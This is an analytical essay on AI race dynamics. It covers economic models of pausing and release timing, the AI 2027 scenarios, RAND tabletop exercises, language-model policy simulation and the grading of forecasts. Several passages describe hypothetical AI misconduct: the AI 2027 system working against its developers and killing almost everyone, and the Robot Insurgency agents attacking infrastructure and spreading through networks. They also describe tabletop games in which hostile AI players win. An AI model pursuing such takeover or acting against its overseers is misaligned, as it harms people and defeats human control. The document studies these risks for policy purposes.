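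Two assumptions largely determine the result. One is that safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing would only add months of exposure. Gan derived the learning rate from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group discussed below, that strict regulation would cut the 75% risk to 40%.

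The other assumption concerns how much the labs want to win. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 from about 1.39, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Gan's labs discount future rewards by 0.25% a month, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates. These two factors alone would make them refuse a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0075. Rivalry for the prize must explain the difference between 0.0075 and 0.083. But Gan set the strength of the rivalry at the value that makes labs put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce that speed, but not whether real rivalry is that strong.

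Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, find a more varied set of outcomes in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can each change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady, independent pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of them. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races. A firm that is ahead may pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Tied firms pause together as long as they have not gone too far beyond what is safe.

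Suppose that two AI firms' profits grow by 5% a year when both race, and that safety advances at 60% of full speed. If the firms pace themselves, developing AI only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow by 3% a year instead. Both would still earn more over time by pacing together if racing carried a constant chance of disaster above 2% a year. But each would be tempted to take the lead, so they might race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its best models for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts.

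Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes instead that stopping is permanent. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends by the point at which the extra profit from a further step no longer covers the extra danger. In one of the paper's examples, that point is

T = ln((β + γ/2) ÷ λ) ÷ κ,

where β is the growth in the prize as a firm's technology improves, γ measures how strongly customers switch to the better product, λ is the initial danger, and κ is how fast the danger grows. With β = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, firms whose customers never switch stop at about 1.0. With γ = 1, they may go as far as 3.5.

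If news of a stop travels slowly, firms can race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop loses business while the danger continues. Faster news mostly helps, although it also gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted work after their pauses in 2026, so a model in which firms can resume describes them better. *Racing to Ruin*, which treats stopping as permanent, would fit a permanent ban or a lab that dismantled its training teams.

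How long a leader can pause alone depends on how quickly its rivals can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a pause by the leader alone with a mutual pause between the leader and a follower six months behind. In its model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% when both race. If both sides respect a mutual pause, the risk falls to 6.7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If the dangerous period at full speed lasted 36 months instead of 18, the 24-month pause would leave a risk of 26.1%. When the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after 12 months, but this result comes directly from the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

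### When to release a model

A developer can train quickly and still release slowly, so release needs its own analysis. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, studies two firms that each decide when to release a model that improves with development time. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × quality(t) × market share.

The first term discounts later income at rate r. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market, where α is more than half, and the other firm gets the rest. The firms ignore harm to society, which falls as quality rises.

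In Qi's numerical example, quality is 1 − e^(−t), the discount rate is 0.1 and the first firm takes 70% of the market. A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, while the best time for society is 2.64. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, when the model has about 32% of its eventual quality, compared with 93% at the best time for society. Competition to be first accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, and the firms' indifference to harm accounts for the rest.

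The size of the first-mover advantage therefore matters enormously. Solving Qi's equation for other values of α gives the following results.

| Share taken by the first firm | Time of first release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A first-mover share of 55% is enough to more than halve development time. Nobody has measured this share for AI models, and it may be small if customers can change suppliers with a few lines of code.

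Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the model's own payoffs imply that one firm should release very early and the other much later, close to the best time for society. If both released at 0.38, each would earn about 0.15. A firm that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21, even with only 30% of the market. Qi treats a cluster of major releases in November 2025 as confirmation, but given these payoffs the cluster is evidence against the model, or at least needs another explanation.

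Firms can also wait too long to deploy AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but may also lead each firm to hold back to learn from its rivals' experience. For example, a company that expects rivals to discover the problems with a new kind of AI agent has a reason to let them release first.

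Qi's preprint compares several rules that governments could impose. A minimum quality standard can produce the best release time if the regulator knows what quality to require. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if firms have to freeze the model during the review. In the preprint's example, a wait of 0.19 would not change the release date, because both firms would finish earlier to keep their place in the queue, and quality at release would fall from 0.32 to about 0.17. If firms are allowed to keep improving the model while they wait, the delay raises quality. A government that wants a waiting period should decide what developers may change during it.

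The preprint describes staged release as a choice of breadth, from 0 (only a research paper) to 1 (everyone), with both harm and market share rising linearly as breadth increases. A narrow release does less harm and teaches the firm about risks before it releases more widely. It also wins less of the market, so stages become fewer and shorter as the first-mover advantage grows. For an AI model that is good at hacking, though, who has access matters more than how many people do. Giving defenders of computer networks early access could reduce harm.

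Gan and Qi also reach opposite conclusions about publishing an AI model openly. In Gan's model, open source slows the race to the pace of the common rule, because every lab publishes every finding at once and none can get ahead. In Qi's model, a lagging firm publishes its AI model to make the market less profitable for the leader, and the leader speeds up to earn money before that happens. Real releases look more like Qi's model, since labs publish selectively and late. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of the ideal and that foreign rivals would see the findings too.

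### Competing countries

Governments often argue for speed on the ground that a lead in AI would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, tests when that would be true. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. Better technology makes wider use possible, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the resulting income pays for more hardware. The leader's advantage is limited because ideas spread to the follower and new capital takes time to install.

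A simplified version shows why small differences matter. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, the spread of ideas closes 30% of the gap each year, and feedback adds 20%. The gap shrinks by a tenth a year and is about 3.5 points after a decade. If feedback adds 40%, the gap grows by a tenth a year and reaches about 26 points. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying inputs, and the gap shrank in some and grew in others. Broad use or reinvested income can be enough to make a leader's advantage last, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. A follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small.

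This gives a bloc a reason to release widely and early, because holding models back would cost it experience and income. But the model leaves out misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals and loss of control. It assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that people can deploy it reliably. Sytsma says the findings hold only if the world has dealt with those dangers. A government can't use the model to judge whether a faster release is worth the risk, because the model assumes the risk is zero.

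### Stories with two endings

Written scenarios can include details that formal models leave out, such as a leaked memo or a frightened official. But the writer also chooses what happens next, which makes it harder to tell how much a strategy contributed to the ending.

The best known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models is close behind. In late 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, they restrict the system, bring in outside safety researchers and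 build a more transparent successor, and people stay in control.

Those endings differ in more than the decision to slow down. In the slowdown, the American government also gives OpenBrain its domestic competitors' compute, so the company can pause and still stay ahead of China. This changes both the row and the column in the earlier compute table. The safety research succeeds too. A reader cannot tell whether the world would have survived if OpenBrain had slowed without the extra compute, or if the researchers had found nothing. Adding an ending for each case would separate the effect of slowing from the effects of extra compute and luck in the research.

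The writers have an interest in the scenario's conclusion. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and the group he leads warns about the dangers of fast AI development. A race that ends in extinction supports that warning. But the group says it aimed for accuracy and did not intend the scenario as a recommendation. The slowdown ending also doesn't make slowing down look ideal, since it leaves a small committee with enormous power. A later section covers how accurate the scenario has been so far.

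Since then, the project has moved on from the case of a single clear leader and set out a plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. A worked example from the project's work that year, which Gan used, has three frontier companies. In it, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if the companies go at full speed and about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both percentages are judgements, and the 40% assumes that the assessors can measure the risk and the government enforces the cap.

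Gan's model shows how easily such judgements can look like independent findings. The 75% and 40% are assumptions, and the 4.1% result depends on both, so the model provides no evidence about the risk itself. When Gan repeated the analysis with a racing risk of 25%, removing the contest between labs closed 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with more than 90% in the main case. Those figures come from removing the contest first. If the order of the two causes is averaged, the contest accounts for 44% and 65% of the gap respectively.

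The project's 2026 work also covers rivalry between countries. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it outlines how the United States and China might keep an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The two countries would not need to trust each other, but each would have to notice a violation in time to respond.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures for competition between the US and China. In the first, American policymakers tighten controls on chip exports, stop Chinese labs from copying the abilities of American models by training on their answers (distillation), and speed up the use of AI in democracies. The democracies lead and set the rules. In the second, policymakers do none of this. Chinese developers catch up and may overtake, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression. Anthropic estimates that acting now could secure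 a lead of 12 to 24 months.

All three policies change at once between these futures, so the comparison can't show which one matters most. Anthropic also leaves out two of the four possible cases, one in which the US tightens controls and China catches up anyway, and one in which the US leaves them unchanged and still keeps its lead. The paper argues against the first, citing an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That makes the case less likely, but policies still need to be tested against it, given Wack's warning about turning points.

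Slowing down isn't among the options either. The paper argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing, so a large lead would make safety easier. It adds that talks with China on safety are more promising when the US is well ahead. This assumes the leader would use its lead to be more careful, but the paper doesn't specify in either future how much of the 12 to 24 months anyone would use that way. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would gain from rules that limit their chips and stop them copying its models. Its argument could still be right, but an American customer who wants cheap models, or a chip company that wants to sell to China, would probably have written different futures.

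### The same reasoning in company policy

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped its promise to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs continued (quoted in Qi). *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

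This resembles half of the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. There too, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, and a rival uses the time to catch up. But in that strategy tied firms also pause together, and a clause that depends on having a lead doesn't apply to them. If every lab adopted the clause, a single leader might wait for a while, but everyone would race once the others had caught up. With several developers close together, the clause might never take effect.

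The clause also loses some of the benefit of a binding promise in the Chicago model, where competitors slow down because they believe the promise. Anthropic's promise lapses when competitors are close. Anthropic could reply that rivals never believed the old promise, or that nobody followed it. A policy of pausing if named competitors also pause, with outsiders checking, would cover the case where developers are tied.

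Some experimental evidence fits the idea that a lead makes caution easier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but built up a risk. Volunteers chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas the danger in the models above is shared, so volunteers might behave differently if they could ruin each other.

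OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company began with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

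OpenAI therefore staged the release by customer and by capability. In Qi's model, a firm that releases narrowly loses market share in proportion. OpenAI could sell a restricted Astra to nearly everyone within days and withhold the capabilities most likely to cause harm, so it gave up much less market share. The first stage was too short to reveal much about misuse by ordinary customers, as Qi would expect of a firm under competitive pressure. Most of the checking had to happen before that stage, and OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development in August for this purpose. The restriction on hacking has no announced end, so it protects people for as long as the safeguards hold and OpenAI keeps it in place.

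### Would the others really go ahead?

Kaplan's remark and Anthropic's clause both rest on a prediction about competitors, as do the arguments of governments that want to move faster because of China. Critics object that people usually assume this prediction without testing it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that "if we don't build it, they will" and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing isn't in the interest of even powerful countries, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and nuclear instability and the winner may not be able to dominate the losers.

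The estimated risk of catastrophe can change the kind of game the firms are in. In the two-firm example, suppose the risk is 70% if both firms race and 65% if only one does, with the prize and the cost unchanged.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −27 | −4 |
| Stop | −39 | 0 |

A firm now does best by copying its rival, racing if the rival races and stopping if the rival stops, because racing alone loses 4. Mutual stopping has become an equilibrium, so neither firm would break an agreement to stop that it expected the other to keep. This happens once the risk of catastrophe from one firm racing alone exceeds 62.5%. If each firm lost 300 in a catastrophe instead of 60, the threshold would be 25%, so a chief executive who takes extinction seriously might prefer to stop alongside a rival even at a fairly modest risk.

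But knowing this isn't enough to make a firm stop. In the second table, a firm should stop only if it thinks the chance of its rival stopping is above 75%. Below that, it does better by racing, even though both firms would prefer to stop together. Similarly, in *Racing to Ruin*, firms that trust each other little always race until disaster, and stopping early becomes possible when they trust each other more.

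Heads of frontier developers have described their situation in almost these terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to achieve. These statements weaken the claim that competitors would race whatever happens. But they are easy to make, and a company that said the opposite would look reckless. They also don't come from Chinese developers, the competitors that American companies and officials mention most often.

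*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same approach to two states that may race or pause on the way to superintelligence, and looks for the costs at which a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. It treats the size of the lead as essential. A country that is ahead may pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. Widening the lead, as Anthropic recommends, could therefore make it easier for the leading government to be cautious and less likely that its rival will be. *2028* considers the first effect, but its two futures leave out the second.

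I think the objection succeeds against the unqualified claim that others would go ahead anyway, because the models disagree about whether they would. Rivals slow down in the Chicago model and partly slow down in Gan's, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a follower uses the leader's pause to catch up. All three results come from assumed payoffs, which no researcher has fitted to what AI companies actually did when a competitor slowed.

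The pauses of 2026 might have shown how rivals respond when one developer slows down, but they lasted only days or weeks, and rivals don't publish how they divide their compute. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could record the share of compute that each developer spends on capability research before, during and after a competitor's pause of several months. If the shares fell during the pause, a developer could slow down first and expect some rivals to slow too. If they rose, only a rule that binds everyone would help, and the common rule in Gan's model would be the relevant comparison.

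## What is learned when people or language models play out a scenario?

The economic models of AI races differ on whether rivals would slow down when one developer does, because they use different assumptions about what rivals want. A tabletop exercise is a structured game in which people play the decision-makers in a scenario and decide for themselves whether to slow down.

### How an exercise runs

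The organisers give each player a role and describe an opening situation. The players make their moves, an umpire decides the results, and everybody discusses the game afterwards. In open-ended war games, players describe their moves in their own words and adjudicators propose the outcomes (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, *Shall We Play a Game?*).

RAND runs a lighter version called "The Day After", which it applied to nuclear proliferation before using it to study attacks on computer networks in *Strategic Information Warfare*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise from RAND's current series about advanced AI, Infinite Potential. Between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security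 Advisor. Players were to represent the interests of their office without imitating anyone who had held it.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They questioned an expert, discussed who was responsible and recommended a response. The second turn was set a week later. AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's networks and had begun taking over factories. The players made new recommendations and reconsidered their earlier ones. Notetakers recorded the questions that divided the players, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they found missing.

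RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' recommendations in the first turn cannot prevent the second. The exercise therefore shows what officials would want in a crisis, but not whether their plans would work.

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build transformative AI, players run countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events and recommends role-play for finding critical decisions, exposing gaps in research and teaching newcomers.

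The game's three lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024, while an independent party questioned them. They reported that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk, that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their governments, and that AI capabilities could change rapidly. The last finding probably comes largely from the rules, since a game's designers decide how fast its technology can advance. The other three are about what players did, but they rely on the facilitators' judgement.

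### What players add to a table of scores

Players can suggest strategies that are missing from a comparison table. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players asked how to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them, and which infrastructure to unplug first. Some proposed building physical shutdown switches into robots, because an attacker might have compromised the software. In the second turn, players wanted an analysis of the rogue AI's motives and a way to communicate with it.

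The players also found that their choice depended on who had launched the attack, which they did not know. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not both prepare to fight China and work closely with it, so they looked for "no-regret" responses that made sense in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres. These responses are a promising start on a robust strategy, although nobody scored them against the alternatives.

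People in the same situation can also reach opposite conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Knowing what a government's officials believe about the risks would therefore help predict its choice. The exercise could not show how China would respond to either policy, because all the players were on the American side.

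An exercise can also show who lacks information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the simulated crisis, governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to share. The researchers suggest using public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information. A compute or release table would not show this problem if its strategies assumed that the government already knew what the developer knew.

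### RAND's 26 games about the economy

The largest published set of results comes from 26 games of Infinite Potential that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, using an Economic Crisis scenario and a Business and Civil Society scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players were former officials, business leaders, people from civil society, AI policy specialists and think tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Notetakers used a standard template, an internal AI tool combined their notes, and the researchers reviewed the result. Infinite Potential also includes a scenario about biological threats, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

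In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could help them. They pointed out that the United States would collect less income tax just as it needed to spend more. They also feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. Competition with China left players without a good option, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position.

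RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance that would begin when job displacement passes a set threshold. This is an adaptive strategy, like the rule for withdrawing a model in the earlier release example. RAND also wants the government to be able to evaluate frontier models itself, to prepare playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, and to test ideas such as a universal basic income before a crisis.

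The near-unanimous warning about jobs is weak evidence that mass displacement is likely, because the games were designed to model economic disruption by AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists who were not reacting to a crisis, and those economists expected only a modest fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, even if AI progressed rapidly. The games provide better evidence about preparation, because people with relevant experience looked for tools to handle sudden displacement and thought the existing ones inadequate.

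### Asking a language model to rate policies

A language model can go through far more policies than a group of players. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2026) uses one to search for policies against three harms that generative AI might cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The policies were combinations of simple measures that members of the public had proposed, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

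The procedure starts with three short stories about each harm, written by GPT-4 in 2024 and set in the United States about five years later. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of measures were in force, so each rewritten story corresponds to one cell in a table of strategies and futures. A model then rates both versions from 1 to 5 on severity (how bad the harm is), magnitude (how many people it affects) and plausibility. If the original scores 4 for severity and 3 for magnitude, and the new version scores 2 and 2, the score for the measures is 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65. The researchers chose these weights, and they discard a set of measures if plausibility falls below 3.

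The researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. A genetic algorithm then searched for good combinations of measures. It scored a batch of random combinations, mixed parts of the best ones, made a few random changes and repeated this until the scores stopped improving. The results below are averages over the three harms.

| Weight on harm reduction, cost and public preference | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
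|---|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Half on harm reduction, a quarter on each of the others | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

A single measure reduced severity almost three-quarters as much as 11 measures did. One good rule might provide most of the benefit. But a language model that has to add a policy to a story may write a happier story whatever the policy is. Rewriting the stories with an irrelevant measure, such as a new font for newspaper headlines, would help to separate these explanations.

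To check the ratings, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 people in the United States to rate six stories each from a set of 18. The ratings of the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude and 0.616 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 stories. If each story counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval for the plausibility correlation is about 0.2 to 0.84.

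Individual people agreed with each other very little. In a larger set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, the average reliability between raters was 0.07, where 1 means full agreement. The model can therefore approximate an average opinion that few individuals may share. The 18 stories also covered three different harms, so the model may have agreed with people partly because both found one harm worse than another. Such agreement would be little help in choosing between two policies against the same harm.

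Most importantly, the check measures how bad a story sounds, and the policy's effect in that story is whatever the model wrote. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. In 67% of the runs where cost had no weight, the search chose at least one measure that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible. One such measure required social media companies to label posts made by AI, which the researchers say nobody can yet identify reliably. The rewritten stories could describe the benefit of these labels without explaining how anyone would apply them.

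The method is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. A search for one harm and one set of weights cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. About two-thirds of the policies it suggested were unique, so policymakers would get a varied list to examine, though they would need other evidence to rank the policies.

### Why a count of outcomes is not a probability

Suppose five out of six games end in a race between countries. Even if the games were a random sample of possible histories, the true chance of a race could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The games are not a random sample. The table shows who played the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

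| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Most players in run 3 were junior analysts, while everyone in run 4 had worked in government. RAND chose this variety to collect more ideas, and it changed the scenario slightly between runs to focus the discussion. Both decisions suit an exploratory exercise, but they make it hard to add up results across the runs. In Two Moonshots, players' advice depended on their beliefs, so inviting more people who feared China would have produced more recommendations to race.

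An umpire's beliefs can also bias the results. If she believes that rivals always break a pause, pauses will fail in every game she runs, and 40 games will be no better evidence for her belief than one. Smith and colleagues say they would need a large enough number of runs of a single scenario before judging which policies are best. More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of the umpire's beliefs or the organisers' choice of players.

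A single game can show that a planner has overlooked something. If one player responds to a staged release by stealing the model, the planner can add theft to the table and examine it there, even if the game doesn't establish how often thieves would try.

### How to compare two strategies fairly

Two games based on the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise show that comparisons between scenarios can easily mislead. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, and the AI systems won easily. These results are only weak evidence that a successful pause needs American leadership, though China's weaker leverage is a sensible reason to think so. There was only one game of each kind, and in the second game China also refused to accept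 American dominance of AI, so the games differed in more than which country was competent and worried. The AI player in the second game also drew the AI's goals at random from a range that included friendly and hostile ones, so an unlucky draw might explain the result.

A fairer test of wide release against staged release, for example, would change only that choice.

1. The organisers write one opening, one set of rules for the umpire and one outcome measure before the first game.
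2. They recruit all the players from one pool and assign them to games at random.
3. In each game, a coin toss decides which release plan the developer must follow. Everyone else may respond freely.
4. Random events, such as the AI's goals, come in matched pairs, so that each draw occurs once under each plan.
5. A second umpire who doesn't know what the organisers are testing judges the outcomes again from the record.

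Comparing how often two plans end in disaster takes many games. Suppose RAND had divided 26 games equally between two plans, ignoring the matching for simplicity, and nine games had ended in disaster under one plan and five under the other. If the plans were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A gap at least as large as ten to four would arise about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 60% and a 40% rate of disaster, the organisers would need nearly 100 games for each plan. With 12 players and two hours a game, the two plans together would take about 4,800 hours of players' time.

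Language models could play many of those games at low cost. CIA's *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a war game that paired six people with AI agents, each with a preset temperament, and reports encouraging but preliminary findings. An article in War on the Rocks calls for war games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical tests, and warns that designers need to calibrate the AI players. A thousand games with one model would measure that model's habits precisely but wouldn't show whether a chief executive or a minister shares them. Organisers could have people play the same opening 20 or 30 times and compare their moves with the model's. If people and the model respond differently to a rival's staged release, for instance, the model's games can't settle how real rivals would respond to one.

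## How well have AI scenarios held up so far?

A scenario can improve decisions even if events turn out differently. For example, a planner who prepared for a chip shortage that never came may still have found a bad clause in a supply contract. A scenario that came true may have helped no one because no one read it. Researchers have collected far more evidence on whether scenarios matched events than on whether they improved decisions.

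### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers to be checked against events. The first full check was *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario. It estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

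| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the group made its prediction. The group expected the score to rise 13 points to 85%, but it rose 2.5 points to 74.5%.

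The group sorted its 15 numerical predictions into categories, averaged the categories, and found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, or roughly 65%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The group thought compute deserved less weight because the real uncertainty is how capable a given amount of it makes a model. That is sensible, but the result ranges from 58% to 84% depending on the averaging method, and the group was grading its own predictions. To its credit, the group preferred the method that gave it a lower score and published the other results.

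The scenario's takeoff, from AI that does all the coding to superintelligence, runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

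Some scores depend on corrections to the forecasts or starting estimates. On METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the scenario team's predicted curve, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. One of the scenario's writers explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start. Good data on uplift are scarce. METR found in a randomised trial that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up on coding.

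*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside assessment, was more favorable. At the end of September 2025, six months after the scenario's publication, it put progress about a month behind, or a little over 80% of the predicted pace. The writer acknowledged that the predictions checked were the easiest to verify.

These grades don't cover the part of the scenario that matters most for choosing a strategy. The two endings don't diverge until late 2027, and the scenario's claims about whether AI systems share their developers' goals are hard to grade at all. As a reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted, nobody can grade a statement that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The error about the head start, which the group mentions only briefly, may undermine the scenario more than the slow benchmark scores do. In the slowdown ending, the leading company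 can pause because it is well ahead. If the top American companies are within two months of each other, the leader has much less room to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also received good marks for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, though that blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*. Readers go back to old scenarios that turned out well and forget the rest, so one success in hindsight is weak evidence for the method. *AI 2027* is better evidence because its writers committed in advance to being graded.

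### A higher mark in August, and a new date in November

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as the working figure. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI sped up, because the group also changed the test. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also split uplift into separate public and internal estimates.

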